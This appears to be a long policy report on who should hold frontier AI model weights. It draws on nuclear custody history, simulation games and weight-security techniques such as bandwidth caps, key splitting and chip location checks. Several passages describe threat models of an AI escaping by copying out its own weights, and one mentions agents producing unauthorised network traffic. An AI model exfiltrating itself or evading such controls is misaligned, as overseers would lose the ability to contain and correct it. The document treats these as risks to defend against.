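*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which two states either race or pause. If the costs of a race exceed the benefits of winning, self-interest can lead both states to a moratorium. Some earlier writers it discusses called the race a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to pause if the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each prefers to race whatever the other does.

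The two models differ on whether one state's restraint reduces the danger. If the rival will race regardless, the expected disaster is the same whether or not the state races, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the rival will pause in return, only racing carries the risk of disaster, and the size of that disaster matters a great deal. Fearon thought two states should be able to solve a trust dilemma easily, simply by talking. That assumes each can see what the other is doing, and a hidden training run is much harder to see than an army crossing a border.

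Neither result overturns the condition for intervention, because they compare only racing, deploying, waiting and pausing, and leave out disabling the other side's project. Adding that choice could support either conclusion, since a state able to stop its rival can safely hold back, which favours a pause, but a state that expects to be stopped has a reason to hurry or hide.

Patell and Guest come closest to testing the promises a pause would depend on. In their signalling models, adapted from Fearon's later work, a promise that would reassure others if a government's aims were fixed can fail if those aims might change. They see more potential in what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that make it difficult or impossible for the state taking them to attack others afterwards. The strongest versions depend on technology that does not yet exist.

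## Precedents and exercises: nuclear weapons, shared institutions and simulated crises

Governments have argued before about who should hold a dangerous new technology. After 1945 the United States had to decide whether soldiers or civilians should hold its atomic bombs, and whether to put the whole field under an international body. Some later institutions inspected technology they did not own, and others divided ownership into shares. These cases involved real officials with a great deal at stake, but nothing they controlled was as easy to copy as a model file.

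| Arrangement | Who held the asset | Who could inspect | Who could stop its use | Who answered for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bombs, 1946 law | Civilian commission | Congress and a military liaison committee | The president | Commissioners, to the president and Congress |
| US bombs, after 1967 | Defense Department | The department, with the commission in a supporting role | The president, with coded locks on some weapons | Commanders, up the chain to the president |
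| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | International authority | The authority's own inspectors | The authority | States that broke the rules, with no veto to protect them |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Each state or its companies | Agency inspectors | The state itself; the UN Security Council can apply pressure | The state, to the agency's board |
| Intelsat | Members, by investment share | Members, through the governing board | The board | The manager, to the board |

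### The bomb in civilian hands

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress chose almost pure state custody. It gave the country's atomic weapons, and all of its plutonium and enriched uranium, to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Companies could run production plants under contract, but the AEC owned any plant big enough to supply a bomb, and its staff inspected the contractors frequently. The AEC could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

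The Act also let the AEC give researchers small amounts of nuclear material, never enough for a bomb, and required it to take the material back from anyone who ignored the safety rules. Officers on a liaison committee had a right to full information about military matters and could appeal AEC decisions to the president through the service secretaries. The president could also direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces, a power that later ended civilian custody.

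Custody of nuclear weapons did not determine who could order an attack. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, says the Act covers physical access to weapons but not their use. The armed forces later held nearly every American bomb but still needed the president's authority, given directly or delegated in advance, to use one.

Both sides argued in technical terms, according to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Norris Bradbury, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, thought the early bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. General Kenneth Nichols replied that the bombs had to be ready in an emergency under a single command, and that crews could rely only on weapons they had handled, assembled and repaired themselves.

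Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, doubts that this account is complete. The journals of David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, show that he thought the military far too eager to use the bomb. He also wanted to protect the new agency's authority, because he believed its first years would determine its later powers.

### How the military got custody

In 1948 President Truman left the bombs with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1950 he began transferring parts of them to the armed forces, first 90 non-nuclear assemblies for training and then components for bases in England and Guam and for some aircraft carriers, while the nuclear cores stayed in the United States. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he sent a small number of complete weapons to Guam under military control without first consulting the AEC.

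In 1961, Belk sent the White House a summary of the AEC's own account of these years (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). In it, Gordon Dean, the AEC chairman in 1951, describes the Guam transfer as the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the reserve.

President Eisenhower went further and in 1953 gave the military nuclear cores to match the assemblies it already had. In 1955 he tried to keep the most powerful bombs, those above 600 kilotons, in AEC custody even when they were on military bases, so the AEC had to post civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships. This was impractical at sea, and from the autumn of 1956 the AEC appointed the commanding officers as its custodians. The AEC formally kept custody, but the officers who would use the bombs now controlled them.

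A 1956 agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Department of Defense also provided for weapons to pass automatically to the military in a defence emergency. Certain commanders could declare an emergency, and had to report the transfer immediately to the president and the AEC chairman. The weapons would return to the AEC when the emergency ended, but the same commanders could decide when it had ended, unless a higher authority did. A 1960 revision removed the automatic transfer and left the decision to the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority.

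By then little remained to transfer, because Eisenhower had given the Defense Department custody of all the dispersed weapons in 1959. According to Wellerstein, the AEC held all but a few dozen of the roughly 1,000 US bombs in 1953, while the military controlled 90 percent of some 18,000 in 1961. The AEC's remaining 10 percent came to about 1,800 bombs, still more than it had held in 1953.

The dispute had begun over democracy and war, but in 1966 the AEC itself proposed giving up the last 6 percent or so of the planned stockpile to avoid duplicating staff. It was keeping people at eight military storage sites for no practical purpose, and handing over the weapons would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. The transfer followed in 1967.

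Wellerstein finds no single decision behind this change. The Soviet bomb and the Cold War made speed seem more important, and later AEC commissioners fought less hard for custody. Weapons design also changed. Early bombs had removable cores that civilians could keep separately, but sealed designs made that harder. Wellerstein adds that engineers could have designed for separate custody if leaders had made it their top priority.

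A rule that a civilian body must hold a frontier model could erode in the same way if the law lets a president send copies to the armed forces when necessary. Each transfer might have a sensible reason, such as a cyberattack that leaves no time to ask for access. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this gradual loss of control in organisations that delegate to software. The nuclear history shows that it can happen to a body with a clear legal mandate, full ownership and a powerful first chairman, but one country's experience under the threat of a Soviet attack is not enough to establish how likely it is.

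The effect of civilian custody while it lasted is also hard to judge. Wellerstein notes that it didn't keep the stockpile small or guarantee against war, but he suspects that a more casual attitude to the bomb in the early years could have been disastrous. The presidents' refusal to treat atomic bombs as ordinary weapons may have mattered more than which agency guarded them.

### A lock between holding and using

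American nuclear weapons abroad raised a different custody problem. According to the US Department of Defense, more than 5,900 were in Western Europe by May 1965, some of them to support allied forces. Moving them all back to civilian stores would have defeated their purpose, so the United States fitted locks to them instead.

In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered permissive links, later called permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, in both American and allied units. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a person who has the weapon from setting it off without the right number. Most of the bombs and longer-range missiles had an electromechanical lock inside the weapon. On other weapons, a combination lock covered the socket for an arming plug, and the plug was kept in a safe designed to destroy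 its contents.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four possible aims for the locks, each technically harder than the last:

1. Stop a mentally disturbed individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

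Wiesner expected the available locks to give strong protection against disturbed individuals and to deter unauthorised use by troops. He did not think the locks could fully achieve the fourth aim unless engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the broadest of five programmes. It would cost about 23 million dollars and take until August 1964.

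The lock makes a second party's consent necessary only if the code is kept apart from the weapon. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the code, including the American officer guarding the bomb. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, and the lock would add little control. Learning that a weapon has a lock is therefore of little use to an outsider who doesn't also know who has the code and how quickly they can release it.

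Withholding the code also risks leaving a weapon unusable if an order cannot get through. The US Navy for many years did not use these locks at sea, where enemies were less likely to capture a weapon and communications with submarines were difficult. It relied instead on procedures that required several people and keys.

People can serve some of the same purposes as a lock. From 1961, state National Guard units operated some of the nuclear-armed air-defence missiles in the United States, but about six regular soldiers at each site controlled access to the warheads. By 1969 the Joint Chiefs were arguing for giving custody to the Guard's own technicians, which they said would simplify procedures and save about 2.2 million dollars. Like the AEC's last custodians, the soldiers were there only to be able to refuse access, and this looked wasteful in years when nothing went wrong.

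A developer could encrypt a model's weights and give the key to somebody else, which would work much like a permissive action link. But a bomb stays locked until the moment of use and can go off only once, whereas a model that serves customers has to stay unlocked for months. Anyone who copies the weights during that time no longer needs the key. Wiesner's fourth aim would be even harder to meet, because destroying a stolen copy would achieve nothing if the thief had made another.

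### The Baruch Plan

The United States also considered giving up national custody. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. It would also license harmless uses and inspect every country. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape it.

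The American officials and scientists who devised the original scheme understood that international ownership would make violations easier to recognise. Inspectors who visit a national uranium plant must work out whether its owners intend to make fuel or bombs. If no country may own such a plant, any national plant is a violation. Deterrence schemes for AI lack a red line this easy to recognise.

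The plan failed largely because the two sides disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States would have disposed of its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own project while the United States still had a monopoly. It proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones first, and to set up controls afterward. Each side was asking the other to give up its protection in return for a promise, which is another example of Fearon's commitment problem.

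American law required the same order of steps. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed during the talks, forbade any exchange of information with other countries, even about industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. A later treaty could override the Act, but until then the Soviet Union would have to accept the safeguards before it received any information.

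The other obstacle was that the plan allowed punishment without a veto. The Soviet government expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in any UN body, so it saw such punishment as punishment by its rivals. On 30 December 1946 the UN commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

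Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin already wanted a bomb. But the order of steps would also be a problem for joint custody of AI. The leading country would be reluctant to hand over its best model before it could verify that others had stopped, and the others would be reluctant to stop while it still had the model. Even a handover would not settle the matter, because the leader could keep a copy of the weights, whereas the authority Baruch proposed could at least have counted the bombs.

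### Inspection without ownership

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has much less power than the agency Baruch had wanted. States and their companies keep their reactors and nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Most countries have accepted these checks on all their nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970.

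Inspectors rely on accounting, supported by seals and cameras. They start with the amount of material that a plant had at the beginning of a period, add what came in and subtract what went out. The result should match the amount they measure at the end:

*missing material* = *opening stock* + *receipts* − *shipments* − *closing stock*

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 30 and has 87 at the end, then 3 kilograms are missing. The inspectors have to find out whether the difference is a measurement error. The agency looks for a loss of 8 kilograms, the approximate amount of plutonium from which it can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb.

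The IAEA cannot confiscate nuclear material or close a plant. Its board can find that a state has broken its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. In Bovens's terms, the IAEA is a forum that can question and judge, but it depends on others to impose serious consequences. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors' absence was a warning to other governments, but it didn't stop the weapons programme.

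Inspections in Iraq had a different weakness. Until 1991 inspectors regularly visited the country's declared nuclear material while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency later sought wider powers to gather information and visit undeclared places. An AI inspectorate that visited only the data centres a government declared would have the same gap.

### Shares and votes in Intelsat

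Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a precedent for sharing the asset itself, because its members owned the system jointly. According to *Intelsat 12*, each member paid an investment share in proportion to its use of the satellites, recalculated every year, and its vote on the board was weighted by that share.

The United States shared ownership from the start and began with about 61 percent of the votes. Under the interim agreement, important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States could block any of them but could not pass one alone. An American company, Comsat, managed the system at first. Moving management from Comsat to the organisation itself was the hardest issue to settle, and full international governance came only by 1980.

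Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that several states can build a strategically important technology together, and that this can benefit the United States more than acting alone. Some current proposals borrow from Intelsat, including Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which would give the United States 52 percent of the votes. The Intelsat case supports the claim that states can build such a technology together. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a bad decision by Intelsat's board could cost money or interrupt telephone calls, whereas a bad decision about a frontier model could harm people in countries that had no vote.

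Allocating votes by use would make that problem worse, because the heaviest users of a model would have the most say over whether to pause it and the most to lose from a pause. Developing countries have objected to weighted voting before. *Lit review of some international organisations* traces the practice from interwar commodity organisations to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and then to a campaign against it in the 1960s and 1970s.

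Satellites are also easier to share than model weights, because all members could use a satellite without any of them being able to take it. In a discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a reader argued that a multilateral project would find it hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Giving members access through a central interface would reduce the risk, but the organisation would then need tighter security than Intelsat did.

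### Kilograms, copies and buildings

When the Atomic Energy Commission delivered a bomb to the Air Force, it no longer had that bomb. Each bomb had one custodian at a time, so historians can trace how custody of the stockpile shifted from one agency to the other. Nobody could track a model's weights this way, because the sender keeps the original and further copies are easy to make.

Model weights can be copied, which removes some of the safeguards in the nuclear arrangements. The 1956 agreement provided for the return of weapons after an emergency, and a clerk could check that they had arrived. A military agency could return a disk of weights and keep a perfect copy. The 1946 Act let the AEC recall material from careless researchers, but a developer that recalled weights could not be sure it had recovered every copy.

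The IAEA's accounting formula fails for the same reason. If a thief copies a model file, the opening and closing stocks are both one, and nothing is missing. An inspector would have to look for signs of the copying, or for somebody running the model.

Computing power is much more like fissile material, because inspectors can compare the amount available with the amount accounted for. A chip working at full capacity for one customer cannot take on another's work at the same time. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its operator can account for 6.9 million of them as declared work or idle time, 300,000 remain unexplained. This comparison helps only if inspectors know about every chip and can trust the records.

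Large clusters are also hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. According to the paper, though, the case for borrowing nuclear institutions would weaken if developers learned to train models across scattered sites, or if better algorithms sharply reduced the computing power they needed.

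Once a model is trained, it can be stored as a file that emits nothing and fits on equipment that satellite photographs would not reveal. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, although serving millions of people still takes many. AI inspectors would therefore be better at detecting a large training run than at finding a stolen copy of a trained model.

Nuclear history also offers a precedent for controlling knowledge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likens AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy probably delayed the German program, but the basic science was already public, and a bomb still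 required enormous plants. An improved training method could be more useful to steal, because a rival with enough chips might use it at once.

The analogy is therefore strongest for supervised and joint custody of large clusters, and weakest for any arrangement that depends on getting weights back. The AEC's experience applies more widely because it concerns how officials give up a power, whatever they are guarding.

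### Games with human players

No government has faced a rival that seemed about to build superintelligence, so precedents cannot show how leaders would react. Some organisations have simulated the situation in tabletop exercises, where players take the roles of leaders, receive news of a developing crisis and decide what to do, while organisers work out the results.

RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which players act as senior American officials at a White House crisis meeting. In one scenario, a wave of cyberattacks turns out to be the work of AI agents that no government controls. The players' first question was who was responsible, because a hostile state and a runaway model call for very different responses. An exercise like this can show that officials lack a procedure or a piece of information. It is much less informative about bargaining, because all the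 players are on one side and the organisers write the other governments' moves.

In the game Intelligence Rising, players run both governments and AI companies over several years of imagined technical progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements and then struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The paper reports recurring patterns that facilitators observed, and does not systematically count how often players seized a company, sabotaged a rival or negotiated.

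The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 about a race between the United States and China. Its games also include a player for the AI systems. This allows the exercises to cover self-custody, but a human has to imagine the model's goals and how well it can hide them. If the player decides that the AI escapes, that decision reflects the player's beliefs and is almost no evidence about models.

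Even a careful count would leave wide margins of error. If players turned to sabotage in three games out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 7 to 65 percent. If they never did so in 43 games, the true rate could still be as high as 6.7 percent. Both calculations assume that the games are independent, which they are not when the same organisers use the same rules and recruit from the same circle of people interested in AI.

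The rules may matter more than the sample size. Players judge for themselves how close a rival is to dominance, but the organisers largely decide how often sabotage works and what retaliation follows. If players often sabotage each other in a series of exercises, the main reason may be that the organisers made sabotage effective and retaliation mild.

AI models can play far more games than officials can. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack, and the researchers varied the scenario to see what changed the models' behaviour. The tournament is evidence of how these models act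 in a simulated crisis, but it cannot replace human exercises because a language model has no voters, career or city to lose.

Organisers of games with human players could also change one thing at a time. They could run the same AI crisis with the weights held by a company in some sessions, a government in others and a joint body in the rest, and assign players to sessions at random. Even if players struck in half the games under one regime and only a quarter under another, a conventional test would need about 60 games under each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

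## Technical tests: whether weights and compute can be guarded, checked and stopped

A law or contract can name the custodian of a model's weights, but the custodian loses exclusive control if anyone else, such as a foreign intelligence service, copies them. Every regime except open weights therefore depends on keeping the weights secure. Regimes that rely on controlling compute also need someone who can find the chips, tell what they are running and turn them off.

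### Five levels of attacker

RAND (2024) published the scale that security specialists still use, in a report called *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each security level (SL) describes the attackers that a system should withstand:

- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **SL3:** crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and the developer's own disgruntled employees.
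- **SL4:** most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, which can run more than a hundred of them a year.
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the last group as an operation equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. RAND defines its top level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. It describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, according to the definition quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

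The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Eight of these were probably beyond any attacker below the SL4 class. The experts largely agreed on what criminals can do but disagreed much more about states, so the estimates are weakest for the attackers that matter most in a contest between governments. The estimates also apply only to a single operation. If a defence stops 98 attempts in 100, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once.

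RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A developer might be able to keep its weights from a rival government but not from its own, so supervised custody could become state custody without any change in the law.

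### Where developers stand

Outsiders have to guess how secure the developers are, because the developers' current security levels are not publicly stated anywhere, a member of the task force that drafted the SL5 standard said in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, put the frontier companies broadly at SL3, which would be enough against criminals and insiders but not against a determined state.

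This is one commentator's opinion, and some incidents in the same essay suggest that even SL3 may be too high a rating. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed information about that model and, separately, the source code of its programming tool. The essay does not report that anyone copied weights in these cases, but a thief who can use a model without its safeguards may not need a copy of the weights while the account stays open.

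Reaching SL3 takes modest effort. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 of the more feasible attack methods, and RAND designed the controls so that a developer could implement them within six to twelve months.

SL5 will take much longer. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, wants it to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Its standard is still a first draft and concentrates on measures that developers cannot add quickly, such as shielded buildings and new chip designs. The task force aims to prepare developers to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it. A government that demands SL5 only after an alarming model appears will probably have to wait some years more for it.

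Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough. They leave open whether SL5, the highest security level, will require government help through classified contracts or new legal powers. If it does, pure developer custody may be impossible at that level, because the state will have a say in who may go near the weights.

Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it could be conveyed in a brief conversation.

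### A terabyte through a narrow pipe

Weights have one property that helps their guards, which is size. The time that a copy takes to leave a building over a network is

*time in seconds* = 8 × *parameters* × *bytes per parameter* ÷ *link speed in bits per second*.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) over a link of 1 gigabit per second, or 8 million seconds (about 93 days) over a link of 1 megabit per second.

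The SL5 draft puts the weights in sealed-off parts of the network called weight enclaves. The hardware at the boundary cannot send data out faster than a fixed rate. Unlike most security measures, this cap works even if nobody has noticed the theft.

A cap also gives guards time to react. The share of the file lost is their delay divided by the full transfer time. At 1 gigabit per second, guards who need an hour to react lose 45 percent of the file. At 1 megabit per second, guards who need a week lose less than 8 percent. But a week may be optimistic, since OpenAI took from May to July 2026 to understand what its own agents' unauthorised traffic meant. A delay of 60 days would let out 65 percent of the file even over the slower link. To lose no more than a tenth in 30 days, a custodian would have to set the cap at about 0.3 megabits per second. The cap has to cover all exits combined, since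 ten links of 1 megabit per second each would carry the whole file in about nine days. If half a byte per parameter is enough for a usable copy, the transfer times are all halved.

But a model's ordinary output has to cross the same boundary. Language models write in tokens, or word fragments, of roughly four bytes each, so 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second per user, that is enough for some 600 simultaneous users. A service with 600,000 simultaneous users needs about 1 gigabit per second, and at that rate a thief could copy out the weights in an afternoon.

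The cap therefore suits a secret model used by a few hundred researchers much better than it suits a commercial one. Thiergart and colleagues say their method assumes that the model is far larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and their network has no connection to the outside. They suggest shrinking the output, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. That helps, but it probably doesn't make the output a thousand times smaller.

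*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic at the network level, whereas SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware. A network-level limit protects the weights only until an attacker controls the network. The SL5 draft would have developers test their defences by trying to get data out, but lets each developer decide how often. Outsiders would learn more if someone other than the developer ran the tests and published the results.

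A bandwidth cap cannot stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the draft also requires two authorised people to be present in the protected rooms at all times. The cap would, however, slow down a model trying to copy itself out, just as it slows down a spy. This makes it one of the few defences against self-custody by escape that do not depend on knowing the model's goals. The draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned models.

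The cap complicates joint custody because each enclave has to sit in a single building, and anything too big for the cap has to travel between buildings on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this rule may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. Five states that wanted SL5 security for a shared model might therefore have to put the whole training cluster in one country, and the other four would have to trust that country's government not to seize it by force.

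### Two signatures, divided keys and sealed chips

Split control is supposed to make such trust less necessary. There are three main techniques, and they give vetoes to different people.

The simplest safeguard is two-party authorization, in which a system refuses to copy or move the weights until two people have approved, so either can block the action. RAND asks for multiparty authorization from SL3 upwards. The SL5 draft adds that at least one approver must come from the small group with the highest clearance. If both approvers work for the developer, this protects the company against a rogue employee but gives outsiders no control. A regulator gets a veto only if one of the approvers is its own official. An administrator can replace an approver who resigns or dies, so whoever appoints the approvers has final control over approvals.

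Requiring two approvals to release a model but only one to stop it avoids delay in an emergency. A single approver can then stop the model for a bad reason, but that is easier to undo than a leak.

Dividing a cryptographic key among several holders is harder to get around, because no administrator can override the division. The classic method is Adi Shamir's, from 1979. Suppose the key that decrypts the weights is the number 7. Somebody draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives three holders one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7, but one alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of holders who have to agree. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic.

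When any three of five holders can together run the model, blocking it takes three refusals. If one holder disappears, two refusals are enough, and if a second disappears, each of the remaining three has a veto. If a third disappears, nobody can decrypt the file, and the model is lost unless there is another copy. Someone could therefore destroy the model by persuading enough holders to lose their keys, even if nobody had the authority to delete it.

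The remaining holders can prevent this by making and dividing a new key while there are still three of them. They also have to destroy every file encrypted under the old key, or the departed holder's share can still help decrypt them. An international body would need rules for this from the start, since a state that leaves in anger is unlikely to hand in its share.

Once the holders have put the key together, the decrypted weights sit on some machine, and the owner of that machine may be able to read them. Secure hardware, or confidential computing, is meant to prevent this. The chip has a secret identity key that never leaves it, which it uses to sign a statement of what it is and what software it is running. Engineers call this attestation. The holder of the decryption key checks the statement and releases the decryption key only to that chip. The weights are readable only inside the chip,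 so the cloud company can run a model that it cannot copy.

In this arrangement, the holder of the decryption key can refuse to let the model start on a new chip. The chip's manufacturer also gains influence, because everyone relies on its guarantee that the chip is genuine. The cloud company can no longer read the weights but can still cut the power. If the key holder disappears, chips that are already running may carry on, but a restart will fail.

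Secure hardware exists, but it falls short of the SL5 draft's requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor for part of their memory protection, and commercial vendors do not claim that their products withstand physical attack. This matters because a cloud company has physical access to every chip in its building. Current chips also cannot stop somebody from leaking data by combining operations that are individually permitted. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that does not depend on the host's processor being trustworthy. It also calls for developers to test a sample of chips before they accept a delivery. For now, a developer that rents its computers relies partly on engineering and partly on its contract for protection from its host.

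All three techniques require approval before the model runs. A holder who later changes their mind cannot stop a running copy unless the approval expires and must be renewed.

### Counting and locating chips

Outsiders who cannot access the weights may still be able to track the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements with a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Suppose states ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a forbidden run, and 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors could miss 1,000 chips and still be confident that nobody was breaking the ban.

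The same error would be unacceptable if they were looking for a stolen model. The one-terabyte file fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so 1,000 hidden chips could run dozens of copies, even allowing for working space.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways of checking that exported chips are where they should be. It calls on-site inspection established but invasive. It gives the same high rating to two novel methods: asking owners to return particular chips at short notice, and measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Video tours that an auditor directs remotely get a lower rating. These are the paper's judgements, not measured error rates.

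If 5 percent of a shipment has gone missing and inspectors pick chips at random, a return request for 59 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that the owner cannot produce. If only 1 percent is missing, inspectors need to request about 300 chips for the same chance. The method fails if owners can get missing chips back before the deadline, and data centre operators will dislike having to take working machines apart.

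Checking a chip's location by signal delay is less trouble for the owner. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, or 600 if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. A server in Kuala Lumpur could establish that a chip is not in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, but not whether it is in Malaysia or Singapore. An owner can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one as long as its identity key stays inside it. A chip in the right place may still fail the check if its network is slow.

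Transformer reports a successful demonstration of chip location technology on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia has since built its own version, which measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A demonstration with a cooperative owner proves that the principle works, but it provides little evidence of how often the method would fail across a hundred thousand chips, some of them held by smugglers.

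The industry has been inconsistent about whether exported chips can be located. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to do this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could certainly do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found the signal method the cheapest of the bill's options, which also include inspections and sworn statements.

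Nvidia took a step towards the bill's requirements on 30 November 2026. It will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where, and will visit customers after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a large trial but a small part of the market. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

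These checks make the chip manufacturer part of the control regime. Nvidia can know more about the world's clusters than most governments do, but it also makes its money selling to the customers it checks. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned the company about whether location features could serve as a back door, which Nvidia denies. Under joint custody or a treaty between rivals, someone other than an American company would probably have to own the landmark servers.

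A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese developer could rent restricted chips in a third country without any smuggling. The Commerce Department gave this as its reason for a new rule on remote access on 16 November, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

### What a cluster is doing

Methods for checking what chips are used for are much less mature. Checking is particularly hard between rival states, because neither will trust a monitoring chip the other made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, outside the AI chips and without any processor that both sides would have to trust. A digital fingerprint is a short number calculated from a large amount of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. An operator who has handed over the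 fingerprints can keep the records private but cannot rewrite them undetected before an inspection.

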